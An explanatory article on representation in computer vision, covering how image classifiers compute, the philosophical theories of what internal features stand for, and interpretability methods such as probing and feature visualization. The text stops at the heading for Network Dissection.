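# Representation in Computer Vision: What the Internal Features of Image Networks Stand For

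## Image networks, their features, and the question of meaning

An image network is an artificial neural network that takes an image as input. The best-known kind, the image classifier, outputs a category, such as "horse" or "fire engine". Other image networks locate objects, estimate depth or match pictures with text. The layers between input and output consist of numbers that no engineer wrote by hand. Researchers who study these layers have found parts that respond to edges, curves, wheels or the heads of dogs. They commonly describe such parts as detectors of those things, or say that the network represents them. Interpretability is the field that makes and tests such descriptions. Whether a description is true depends partly on how the network works and partly on what it takes for one thing to be about another, a problem philosophers studied long before neural networks existed.

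### One photograph, from pixels to scores

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, a classifier built for that year's ImageNet contest, which involved sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. GoogLeNet receives a colour photograph of a horse in a field as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. Nothing in these 150,528 numbers marks where the horse ends and the grass begins.

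The first layer is a convolution with 64 filters, each a block of 7 by 7 weights for each of the three colours. The network lays a filter over one patch of the photograph, multiplies every pixel value by the weight that covers it, and adds up the products. It then applies the rectified linear function, f(z) = max(0, z), which replaces a negative sum with zero. The network moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation. Each of the 64 filters produces a map of 112 by 112 numbers, which are large wherever the patch matches the filter's pattern of weights. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in their review *Deep learning* that the network uses the same weights at every position because a motif that can appear in one part of an image can appear anywhere in it.

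Later layers do the same to the maps below them instead of to pixels. Pooling steps in between keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the maps. The grid falls from 112 by 112 to 7 by 7 on the way up while the number of maps grows from 64 to 1,024, so that a single number near the top can depend on a large part of the photograph, such as a whole head or flank. GoogLeNet then averages each of the 1,024 maps into one number and computes 1,000 scores from these averages, one score per category. If "horse" is on the list, its score is

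s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄a₁₀₂₄ + b

where the a's are the averages, the w's are the weights for "horse" and b is a constant. A final function, the softmax, turns the 1,000 scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the category with the largest number is the output. The scores come in degrees. For a photograph of a Samoyed, a white wolf-like dog, LeCun and colleagues print a score of 16 for "Samoyed", 5.7 for "papillon" and 0.4 for "white wolf".

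Many newer image networks do not use convolutions. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the photograph into squares, typically of 16 by 16 pixels. The horse photograph gives 196 of them. A learned matrix converts the 768 numbers in each square into a vector (a list of numbers, 768 long in the smallest version of the network and 1,280 in the largest), and the network adds to it a learned vector that depends on the square's position. The network also adds one extra vector, the classification token, to the sequence. In every layer, an operation called self-attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture drawn from the whole sequence, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match one another, and a small network then processes each vector separately. After 12 to 32 such layers, the network computes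 the class scores from the classification token. Unlike a convolution, which is built to combine neighbouring pixels, the vision transformer has to learn from data which squares lie next to each other.

None of this makes a network good at horses. Before training, the correct category is unlikely to get the highest score. Training with labels, as LeCun and colleagues describe it, presents an image together with its correct category and computes an error E, the distance between the scores that came out and the scores that should have. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the output and finds, for every weight w, how much E would rise or fall if that weight increased by a tiny amount. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

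w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats over small batches of images until the error stops falling. The standard ImageNet collection supplies 1.3 million labelled photographs for the purpose. The labels touch only the output. Nobody instructs a filter halfway up the network to respond to manes or hooves. If one comes to do so, that is the result of a very large number of small corrections, each of which served to reduce an error in the final scores.

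Labels are one of three main sources of the error that training reduces. The second is self-supervised training, in which the network predicts a hidden part of the data, such as masked patches of a photograph, from the rest. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) describes this as filling in the blanks. The third is training on images with captions, in which the network learns to give a photograph and its own caption similar vectors and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones.

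### Units, activation vectors and directions

A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a channel, which is a filter and the map it produces. Its activation is the number or map of numbers it outputs for a given image. Researchers say a unit "fires" when its activation is well above zero. Units that the network computes at the same stage form a layer, and the activation vector lists all the activations in one layer for one input. In GoogLeNet's final average-pooling layer, this vector has 1,024 entries, so each image corresponds to a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space.

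A direction in activation space assigns a fixed weight to each unit in a layer. Suppose a layer has only three units, with activations (2, 0, 1) for the horse photograph, and take the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which is how far the photograph lies along that direction. A single unit is the special case in which one entry is 1 and the others are 0. The 1,024 weights of the horse score above also define a direction, and the score rises as a photograph lies further along it.

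The meaningful quantities in a layer need not line up with its units. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions in a layer's activation space, whether or not those directions coincide with units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls the hypothesis unproven but treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

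### Intentionality

Philosophers call the aboutness of a state its intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry describes it as the power of minds to have states that stand for things, properties and situations. The word does not mean intending to act. An intention to buy a horse has intentionality, but so do a fear of horses and the belief that a horse is in the field. The term goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the underlying picture is of a bow that can be aimed at different targets.

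The philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern discussion in 1874. In an appendix of 1911, he pointed out a difficulty with it. An ordinary relation requires both of the things it relates to exist, whereas thinking requires only the thinker to exist. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, there must be a Caesar, but someone can love Anna Karenina or admire Sherlock Holmes though neither exists. Brentano wondered whether thinking should count as a relation at all, since its object may not exist.

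This oddity matters for image networks because the links that researchers can measure in them are ordinary relations. A unit's activation can rise and fall with the presence of horses only if some of the pictures contain horses. But if a state can be about a horse when no horse is there, then what makes it about a horse cannot simply be its link to a horse on that occasion. In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) allow for states that stand for something non-existent, such as an imagined unicorn. They also note that when a brain imagines or hallucinates, it is unclear what sensory data its state would be a function of.

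Brentano also held that only mental phenomena have intentionality. Taken strictly, this would mean that a network without a mind has none. Yet words and pictures also stand for things, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces their content to the people who use them to convey their thoughts. One position in GoogLeNet's output plausibly means "horse" in this derived way, because people chose the categories and assigned each word a position. A unit in the middle of the network has no such label. If it stands for anything, it must do so for some other reason, perhaps because of what activates it or how later layers use it. One family of theories, teleosemantics, explains what a unit represents by its function.

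### Two senses of "representation"

Machine learning usually uses the word "representation" without such requirements. LeCun and colleagues define representation learning as a set of methods by which a machine fed with raw data discovers the representations it needs for classification, and Bengio and colleagues call activity vectors representations without further argument. The 1,024 averages are a representation of the horse photograph in this engineering sense because the network computed them from it. Baker and colleagues point out that in the most permissive version, any non-constant function of the data counts as a representation. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and green leaves represent past sunlight.

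This permissiveness is useful because it lets researchers ask which of two encodings is more compact, or easier to learn from, without first settling what a real representation is. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) criticise some of the larger claims built on the word but still regard the engineering usage as well motivated.

If a state represents whatever it carries information about, it cannot misrepresent anything. Baker and colleagues ask the reader to imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first this person reaches to the left for things that are on the right, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet their brain states depend on the scene as reliably as before, so they carry just as much information about it. Information also doesn't determine which one thing a state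 represents. Certain cells in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright strip beside a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects in the world and a fragment of texture, and in the permissive sense it plausibly represents all three. A horse unit that also fires for cows at night raises the same difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. Based on information alone, the unit might just as well stand for "horse or cow at night", in which case firing for a cow at night is not an error.

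In philosophy, a representation is a state that is about something and can be wrong about it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe representations as internal components whose function is to encode information about things outside the system and so drive appropriate behaviour. They suspect that the looser usage relies on this stricter one, since engineers presumably chose the word because they assumed that activation patterns have this function. This is a guess about the engineers' motives, but a plausible one. Landau and Keren also see the two usages as connected. In their view, engineers use the word without an account of what determines a representation's content, which is harmless until someone draws conclusions about what a network represents.

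Baker and colleagues go beyond a simple split between loose and strict notions of representation. They distinguish states that merely carry information, states that carry it in a form the system could use, and states that the system does use. In their view, the more demanding notions serve different research projects and are not more correct. But the demanding notions are the relevant ones for the claim that a unit represents horses, because that claim is of interest mainly as an explanation of what the network does, including its mistakes.

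### Vehicle and content

Even when "representation" is used in its strict sense, the word "feature" is ambiguous. Interpretability researchers use it more often than "representation", and the philosopher Iwan Williams pointed out in his post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024) that they apply it to both parts of the network and things in the picture. He takes his evidence from two of the field's most influential papers. In their 2020 paper on circuits (groups of connected units that carry out a computation), Olah and colleagues write that "Features are connected by weights", which makes a feature a part of the network. But they also mention neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of a dog. Elhage and colleagues, in a 2022 paper, mostly use the word for things in the picture to which a neuron responds, such as the colour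 red or a dog's snout, but they also call curve detectors a feature, and these are parts of the network.

Williams's remedy is an existing distinction from the philosophy of mind, between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what that state represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In an image classifier, possible vehicles include the activations of particular units and directions in activation space, and possible contents include curves, fur and dog heads. The distinction separates two kinds of research question, and an experiment may answer one without answering the other. Some questions are about content, such as whether a network represents dogs or only fluffy-looking things. Others are about vehicles, such as which layer holds the curve detectors and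 whether each detector is a single unit or a direction across many units.

Later papers still use "feature" in both senses. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a property of the input that the activations encode, while *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers disagree even about the internal sense. Some apply the word to neurons, and others to linear directions or to the nodes of a circuit. Some writers now use separate terms. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) reserves "feature" for the pattern in the input, "feature vector" for the direction that encodes it, and "feature activation" for the number that measures how strongly the pattern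 is present.

A reader who replied to Williams's post doubted that the habit would change and was more troubled by a different ambiguity, which is that researchers find some features through their statistics and others through their effect on the whole computation. This worry is serious, but it concerns how to find vehicles and contents, and it is hard even to state when the same word is used for both.

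From here on, "feature" means a unit or direction inside the network, and "property" or "object" means what the feature may stand for. "Represents" has its strict sense. "Horse unit" means only a unit that fires for photographs of horses and implies nothing about the unit's content.

Suppose researchers find such a unit deep in the classifier, one that fires when there is a horse in the picture. The unit is a candidate vehicle, but its content is still open, because the photographs that excite it may also share a brown coat, a four-legged outline, a rider, a fence or a stretch of grass. Every horse also reaches the network as an arrangement of pixels, so the unit might stand for the animal itself, which philosophers call the distal object, or for the proximal pattern that the animal leaves in the image. It might also stand for nothing and merely correlate with horses, as a fast pulse correlates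 with excitement.

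## Theories of what gives an internal state its content

Whether the horse unit represents horses depends partly on what makes an internal state a representation and what makes it stand for one thing rather than another. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls the latter the "content question" and concedes that it has no agreed answer, even though psychologists and neuroscientists routinely explain behaviour by what brain states represent.

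### Information and the disjunction problem

The simplest theory starts from correlation. Smoke means fire because the two go together, and likewise the horse unit means "horse" because it fires when the picture contains a horse. The philosopher Fred Dretske developed this idea in a 1981 book, where a state R indicates a condition C if the probability of C, given R and suitable background conditions, is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* repeats his example of a doorbell. If only visitors ever ring the doorbells in a neighbourhood, a ring indicates that someone is at the door. If squirrels start ringing them too, a ring no longer indicates a visitor.

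The disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed against such theories, can be put in numbers. Suppose a researcher shows the network 1,000 images, of which 100 show horses and 50 show cows at night. The unit fires for all the horses, for 40 of the cows and for nothing else. Mutual information measures how closely the firing goes with a property: it is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p is

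H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The unit fires for 140 of 1,000 images, so the uncertainty about whether it will fire is H(0.14), or 0.584 bit. It fires for all 100 horse images and for 40 of the other 900. Learning whether an image shows a horse therefore leaves 0.9 × H(40/900) = 0.236 bit of uncertainty, and the mutual information is the difference, 0.348 bit. The unit fires for 140 of the 150 images that show a horse or a cow at night, and for no others. Learning whether an image is one of those 150 leaves 0.15 × H(140/150) = 0.053 bit, so the mutual information is 0.531 bit.

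| Candidate content | Images | Images that make the unit fire | Mutual information with firing | Probability of the candidate, given firing | Probability of firing, given the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 100 | 100 | 0.35 bit | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Cow at night | 50 | 40 | 0.09 bit | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Horse or cow at night | 150 | 140 | 0.53 bit | 1.00 | 0.93 |

If the unit represents whatever it correlates with best, then it represents "horse or cow at night" rather than "horse". Dretske's stricter test gives the same result, because only the disjunction has a probability of one when the unit fires. "Horse, or one of those 40 cows" is an even better match, since it removes all 0.584 bit of uncertainty. With that content, the unit has made no mistakes on these images. A similar content will cover any new image that makes it fire, so no firing would ever count as an error.

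The last column of the table suggests a possible solution. If the content is whatever guarantees that the unit fires, "horse" qualifies and "horse or cow at night" doesn't, because the unit didn't fire for ten of the cows. But this rule causes problems in other cases.

### Animal, light or pixel pattern

The unit also carries information about every link in the causal chain from the animal through the reflected light to the pixel pattern. In philosophy, the distality problem is to explain why the unit's content is the animal rather than a later link in this chain.

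The network receives only pixels, so for a given pixel pattern, the unit responds the same way whether or not a horse is present. If horses guarantee that the unit fires, and do so only by producing the pattern, then the pattern guarantees it too. The rule that excluded cows from the unit's content therefore allows the pixel pattern as content. Under a different rule, the content is whichever candidate is most probable when the unit fires. This sometimes favours the animal over the pixel pattern, but a disjunction is never less probable than one of its members, so "horse" can never be more probable than "horse or cow at night".

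Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, show that this trade-off holds across a large family of theories. They examined 8 theories that determine content only from probabilities among causes and effects, along with 240 combinations of them. Some solve the disjunction problem and some solve the distality problem, but none solves both. The failures are more significant because the tests were lenient, with a theory passing if it gave the right answer for even one probability distribution. The result does not apply to theories that add something to the probabilities, and Roche and Sober take it as a reason to look at those.

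Dretske encountered the distality problem with marine bacteria whose tiny internal magnets pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free sediment where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them will lead them up to their deaths. If their internal magnets represent oxygen-free water, this is an error, but if they represent the direction of the local magnetic field, there is no error. Dretske argued in 1986 that a creature's state is definitely about a distant thing only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect that same thing, because then no fixed list of nearby signals could be the content instead. The philosopher Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, when the list is complete. An image network whose weights no longer change is in much the same position, because the set of pixel patterns that make its horse unit fire is fixed, though enormous.

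### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987 with a refinement in 1990, looks at how the causal links depend on one another. The unit means "horse" if horses make it fire and anything else that makes it fire does so only because horses do, but not the reverse. Cows at night set off the unit because they look enough like horses, so if horses stopped setting it off, cows would presumably stop too. If further training stopped the unit from firing for cows, it would still fire for horses. Because the dependence runs only one way, firing for a cow is an error. The account does not refer to the unit's purpose or its past.

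A researcher could in principle test such claims by changing a network's weights, but the outcome would depend on what the unit responds to and how the researcher breaks the link. If the unit responds to any large four-legged outline, the horse link and the cow link both depend on the outline link, and neither depends on the other, so the content comes out as "four-legged outline". The pixel pattern raises the same difficulty, because horses would not activate the unit if the pattern didn't. Fodor's usual defence is that there is no single pattern. A horse seen from the front and a horse grazing in profile produce different images, and the unit could stop responding to one while still responding to horses. This defence works against each pattern taken alone, but it is less convincing against the whole set of patterns, which is fixed in a trained network.

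The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Fodor's laws apply to an "intact" perceiver, which seems to mean one whose parts work properly. A theory meant to do without functions may therefore need them. Applying it to the horse unit would require specifying which changes to the weights count as damage.

### Content from function

Teleosemantics starts from this need. On the usual account, the function of a part is the effect for which natural selection, or a similar process, favoured parts of its type. A pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin even if it is diseased and secretes none. Error is possible for the same reason, since a state can have the function of indicating horses and still occur in response to a cow. If training a network is similar enough to natural selection, the horse unit may have a function, but teleosemanticists disagree about how a function determines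 content.

In Ruth Millikan's theory, first published in 1984, a representation's content depends on the systems that use it, which she calls its consumers. Her standard example is the frog, which snaps at anything small, dark and moving. The consumer is the frog's prey-catching system, which spread because snapping sometimes fed frogs, and snapping fed them only when there was food in front of them. The frog's visual state therefore means "frog food". For the horse unit, the consumer is the part of the network that computes the scores. When the unit's firing helped produce a correct score for "horse", there was a horse in the picture. Firing for cows at night did not help, so cows are not part of the content, however well they correlate with the unit. The unit does not have to be reliable, either. A beaver slaps its tail on the water to warn others, and the splash can mean danger even if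 most splashes are false alarms, as long as diving for cover has helped beavers survive often enough.

Critics object that Millikan's conditions are too specific. An infected fly does not benefit the frog, and neither does a fly with a crow next to it, so perhaps the content is "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Paul Pietroski made a related objection using imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives the kimu a brain state that occurs in response to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. By Millikan's theory the state means "no snorf here", even though a kimu that has never seen a snorf would readily approach a group of them around a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence. She points out that if a tortoise could represent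 only what acts on its senses, it could not think about food at all, because nutritional value is invisible.

Karen Neander's rival version starts from the system that produces the state. A visual system may have the function of responding to certain causes, and the state's content is the cause that the system was selected to respond to. The frog's eye and brain cannot respond to nutritional value, so they cannot have been selected to do so. The frog's state therefore represents something small, dark and moving. By the same reasoning, the kimu represent red. A system selected to respond to an object is also selected to respond to the light from it. Neander addresses this distality problem by arguing that the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and never the reverse, so the state represents the object.

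The two theories disagree about whether the horse unit makes an error when it fires for a life-size plastic horse. On Millikan's theory, it does if training rewarded the network only for live horses. On Neander's theory, the unit represents a visible configuration, such as a horse-like shape and coat, and the plastic horse has that configuration, so firing for it is correct. Her theory also makes it less clear that firing for the cow at night is an error, since it is one only if the cow lacks the configuration the unit has the function of responding to. Neander argues that the contents her theory assigns fit the science of vision better, because mainstream theories hold that the visual system represents visible surfaces before anything hidden behind them. This argument is good for early stages of processing but weaker for a unit close to the output.

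### Indeterminate functions

Fodor objected that all such theories rely on functions, which are indeterminate. If flies and small, dark, moving things always coincided where frogs evolved, then snapping at one was as beneficial as snapping at the other. The standard reply is that a trait's function depends on which of its effects caused it to be selected. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is the heart's function.

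This reply only partly solves the problem, because several things can each play a causal part in selection. In Neander's example, a gene changes an antelope's haemoglobin so that the animal takes up more oxygen. It can then graze on higher ground, which improves its diet and health. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. In the frog's case, both the small dark shape and the nutrition contributed to selection. Millikan's and Neander's theories each pick out one step as the content, so each gives a determinate answer, but we cannot tell from the history of selection which theory is right.

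Frances Egan, commenting on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, argues that neither informational nor teleological theories single out contents as fine-grained as those we ordinarily attribute to minds. Daniel Dennett holds that indeterminacy in such cases does no harm, and David Papineau expects it in creatures without separate beliefs and desires. Their tolerance of indeterminacy seems reasonable for a unit in an image network, within limits. It matters little whether the unit means "horse" or "horse-shaped animal", but the choice between "horse" and "horse or cow at night" determines whether the network made 40 mistakes or none.

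### Swampman and functions acquired by learning

A thought experiment by Donald Davidson (1987) raises a different problem for theories that base content on a history of selection. Particles in a swamp happen to form an exact physical copy of Davidson. This Swampman talks and behaves as Davidson would, but he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so under these theories he has no beliefs or perceptions. The equivalent for image networks is a random number generator that happens to produce the weights of a trained GoogLeNet. The horse unit in this network would fire for the same photographs and have the same effects as the trained one, but under these theories it would represent nothing. A downloaded copy of GoogLeNet does have the required history, because its weights were copied from the trained ones. Landau and Keren consider the problem especially relevant to artificial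 systems, because a theory that derives content solely from evolution has difficulty accounting for content in anything that did not evolve.

Some defenders of teleosemantics try to weaken the intuition that Swampman has thoughts. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a replica of his old car, identical except that the needle of its fuel gauge doesn't move with the fuel. Nobody designed this gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing at anything, even though we are tempted to call it broken. Others, including Millikan and Neander, say that intuitions about Swampman are irrelevant. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but wasn't H₂O would not be water. Similarly, Swampman's states could resemble thoughts without having what makes thoughts represent. Fodor objects that science should classify things by their causal powers, and that Swampman's states have exactly the same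 powers as Davidson's. But by that principle a dialysis patient's failed kidneys would not count as kidneys, and biologists do not classify organs that way.

The Swampman case is probably less damaging for image networks than for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of its force comes from consciousness, because it is hard to believe that Swampman could have a sensation of red without its seeming to him that something is red. Few people have a similar intuition about a channel in GoogLeNet.

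Shea keeps the appeal to history but widens it. In his theory, a system has a task function when it produces some outcome robustly, across varying circumstances, and a stabilising process helps to explain why it does so. He lists three such processes: natural selection, contributing to an organism's survival, and learning with feedback. The system performs its task using internal states that bear useful relations to the world, and a state's content comes from the relation that explains the success. If the task is to label photographs of horses as "horse", the unit's correlation with horses helps to explain how the network does this, while its correlation with cows at night explains only failures. On Shea's account, the 0.35-bit correlation can therefore determine the content even though the 0.53-bit one is stronger.

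According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that a newly formed Swampman would not have settled content at first. Swampman could acquire it through learning, as feedback began to shape his behavior. This makes the verdict on Swampman easier to accept, but it also makes content depend on identifying the system's task correctly.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) identifies a limit of teleosemantics that Shea's wider notion of history does not obviously remove. Teleosemantics explains what a state represents in a system that already uses its states in an organised way, but it takes that use for granted and so cannot also explain how such a system first comes about. At the start of training, the activations of what will become the horse unit already affect the scores, but nothing in the network yet relies on them as a sign of horses. If the unit later represents horses,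 teleosemantics does not clearly indicate when it began to.

### Structural resemblance

The theories described so far all treat a representation as something that tracks an object. William Ramsey argued in 2007 that tracking is not enough to make something a representation. A sensor in an automatic tap detects hands and turns on the water, but it does not stand in for hands in any reasoning or planning. Ramsey calls such devices receptors and includes the brain's "edge detectors" among them. By his standard, a horse unit that merely passes a signal along would also be a receptor.

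The alternative is a representation that works like a map. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, use the example of the New York subway map, whose lines and dots have the same pattern of connections as the tracks and stations. A passenger can use that pattern to plan a route without leaving the platform. Many unrelated things could share the pattern by accident, so resemblance alone is not enough for representation. The psychologist Randy Gallistel therefore adds two conditions. Information must flow from the thing represented to the structure that represents it, and the system must be able to deal successfully with the thing by manipulating the structure. In a model of the brainstem network that holds the eyes steady, for example, the network's stable states lie along a line in the space of its possible activations, in the same order as the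 corresponding eye positions.

A single activation can resemble little more than a scale from low to high, so on this theory a whole layer is a better candidate for a representation. If the activation vectors for horses lie closer to those for zebras than to those for fire engines, and later layers use these distances, then the layer may represent how the objects resemble one another, with the horse unit contributing to that representation. Morgan and Piccinini describe a similar view of place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. In an influential model, these cells together form a map of the surroundings, and its developers warn against calling any one cell a representation.

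Structural theories thus give a better account of what makes something a representation, but they do not solve the disjunction problem. Two different domains can have the same structure, in which case the flow of information or the system's task must determine which one the layer represents. Structural representation is also not limited to things with minds. Morgan and Piccinini find it in plants, so its presence in an image network would not show that the network has a mind.

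### Content as the theorist's gloss

Deflationary views question whether there is a fact about what the horse unit represents, which the theories so far have assumed. Interpretivists such as Dennett and Davidson hold that we ascribe beliefs and desires to a system to make sense of its behaviour, and that when two interpretations predict that behaviour equally well, nothing further makes one of them correct. Egan applies a similar idea to cognitive science. In her view, the substance of a computational explanation is the calculation a mechanism performs, and talk of content is a "gloss" that connects the calculation to the task the scientist wants to explain. Eliminativists go further and say that a "representation of a horse" is a type of state that plays a role in processing images of horses and isn't about anything.

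On this view, a complete account of the horse unit consists of the function from pixels to its activation and the effect of that activation on the scores. "Horse" is a convenient label for explaining how the network sorts photographs. An engineer trying to find out why the network fails after dark might find "horse or cow at night" more useful. The two labels serve different purposes, so they do not conflict, and the disjunction problem largely disappears.

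Morgan and Piccinini object that deflationists do not explain why ascribing content to internal states is so useful if the states have none. Egan's view suggests that it is useful because it lets us explain how a calculation accomplishes a task. If a network's task is to label horses, for example, a description that never mentions horses cannot show how the calculation accomplishes that. This answer is strongest for image classifiers, because people chose their categories. It is weaker for the frog, whose task nobody set, and for networks trained without labels.

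### The conditions that recur

Three conditions recur in these otherwise incompatible theories: a representation carries information, something uses it, and it can be wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) turns these into criteria for networks, following earlier work by Harding. Let h(x) be the activations for an input x, and let Z be a property.

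- **Information**: h(x) has enough mutual information with Z for a probe, a separate classifier trained on the activations, to read Z from them.
- **Use**: removing the information about Z from h(x) makes the network worse at its task.
- **Misrepresentation**: copying the activations from an input that has Z into the processing of one that lacks it makes the network more likely to treat the second input as if it had Z.

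For the horse unit, a researcher would train a probe, silence the unit, and then copy its activation for a horse into the network as it processes an image of an empty field, to see whether the score for "horse" rises. A unit that passes all three tests does much more than correlate with horses. But it could pass them equally well with Z defined as "horse or cow at night", because the unit has even more information about that property, removing the information would do similar harm, and an empty field contains neither animal. The tests help to show that the unit represents one of these properties or something close to them, but they don't settle which.

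*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses the same three criteria and ties content to causal role. A researcher proposes a simplified causal model of the network with a variable for, say, whether there is a horse. An internal state has that content if it has the same causal role in the network as the variable has in the model. The paper approaches misrepresentation through networks that match such a model closely but not perfectly. The horse unit would be an example, with the 40 cows as the mismatches. But a model with the variable "horse or cow at night" would match more closely, so there must be a reason besides closeness of fit to prefer the simpler model.

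Baker and colleagues add a further condition, that the information be in a usable format. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but recovering it takes a great deal of further processing. Later stages of the visual system hold it in a form that a simple linear readout can extract. Usable information may still go unused. For example, a rat's brain might hold the texture of a maze's walls in a usable form even though the texture doesn't help the rat find food. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish between carrying information, carrying it in a usable form and using it.

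Level 1 is the permissive notion of representation common in machine learning. The horse unit meets it if the unit's activation depends statistically on whether a horse is present. Level 1 does not settle which of the properties correlated with the activation is the unit's content, or what would count as an error.

At Level 2, the information must be relevant to a goal, in a format that the system could use, or both. This introduces a notion of error. People often see faces in electrical outlets. If a face-selective brain region responded identically to faces and outlets, at Level 1 it would represent "face or outlet". At Level 2, if the region's task is to recognise other people, responding to an outlet is a mistake. The same reasoning would make "horse" the content of the horse unit. But the researcher has to supply the task, and Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about it. The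 researcher also has to assume what kind of readout the system can perform. Information that is relevant and easy to extract may still have no effect on what the system does.

Level 3 requires that the system use the state. The evidence comes mainly from interventions, such as stimulating a brain region or silencing a unit and observing what changes. A misrepresentation is then a state that led the system to act as if something were the case when it wasn't. But an effect on behaviour does not determine what the state represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades which part of the frog's brain drives its snapping, but the debate over whether the content is "frog food" or "small moving object" continues. A stroke might also disrupt the snapping without revealing anything about what the damaged cells represented. Level 3 also excludes states that do not yet have a use, such as a phrase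 in a foreign language that someone has memorised by sound and will only later understand.

When Baker and colleagues polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some placed their own thinking at a higher level than their publications, and none placed it lower. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that researchers who report that a layer "represents" something may believe more than their evidence establishes.

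## Labelling a single unit by the images that excite it

Researchers usually name a unit after the images that make it fire most strongly. For the horse unit, they would run a large set of photographs through the network, rank them by the unit's activation, and look at the top-ranked ones. This is quick and works for any unit, but the top photographs may have more than one thing in common. One well-studied unit in GoogLeNet responds to curves, but many of the photographs that excite it most show clocks, so someone who looked only at those could reasonably call it a clock detector.

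### Feature visualization

Feature visualization constructs an image instead of picking one. It works like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Starting from random noise, it uses backpropagation to adjust every pixel in small steps that raise the unit's activation. The result approximates

x* = arg max [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

where a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, R(x) is a penalty called the regulariser, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

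The regulariser's role is easiest to see in a first-layer unit. Ignoring the rectified linear function, its activation is a weighted sum of pixel values, a(x) = w·x. Without a penalty, the best image sets every pixel with a positive weight to its maximum and every pixel with a negative weight to its minimum. If R(x) is the sum of the squared pixel values, the optimum lies where w − 2λx = 0, so x* = w/(2λ), and the visualization is a picture of the filter. Deeper units have no such formula. Many different images excite them strongly, and most of these images look like noise to a person. The regulariser helps determine which one the procedure finds.

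Feature visualization dates from 2009, and much of the later work on it, reviewed in *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), has gone into better regularisers. Early regularisers penalised differences between neighbouring pixels, blurred the image between steps, or required the activation to survive small transformations of the image. Later methods adjusted the waves that make up an image instead of its pixels. MACO, a 2023 method, fixes the strength of each wave at that of a typical photograph and adjusts only its phase. Other researchers used a generative network to draw the image, which produces realistic pictures but makes it unclear which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

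Görgün and colleagues tested the older methods by visualising the output units of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and feeding the pictures back into it. The network assigned the intended category to only 21% of the pictures made with the wave-based method and 29% of MACO's, but to 99.9% of those made with VITAL, their replacement. VITAL adjusts the image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as they do for a set of real images, rather than maximising the unit's activation. For a unit in the middle of the network, that set consists of the patches of real photographs that excite it most. VITAL also weights the activations by their relevance to the unit, so that grass behind an animal is less likely to appear in the picture of a unit that responds to ears. CLIP, a separate network trained on images with captions, recognised 67% of VITAL's pictures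 for ResNet-50 and 69% of real photographs.

VITAL's pictures are easier to recognise, but as evidence they are less independent of the unit's top photographs. In the older method, every detail is there because it raised the activation or lowered the penalty, so the picture can show that a unit with clocks among its top photographs responds to curves. VITAL fits its picture to the top photographs, so the result is closer to a summary of them. The relevance weights remove some details that merely accompany the unit's preferred pattern, but only as reliably as the method that computes them.

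### Network Dissection

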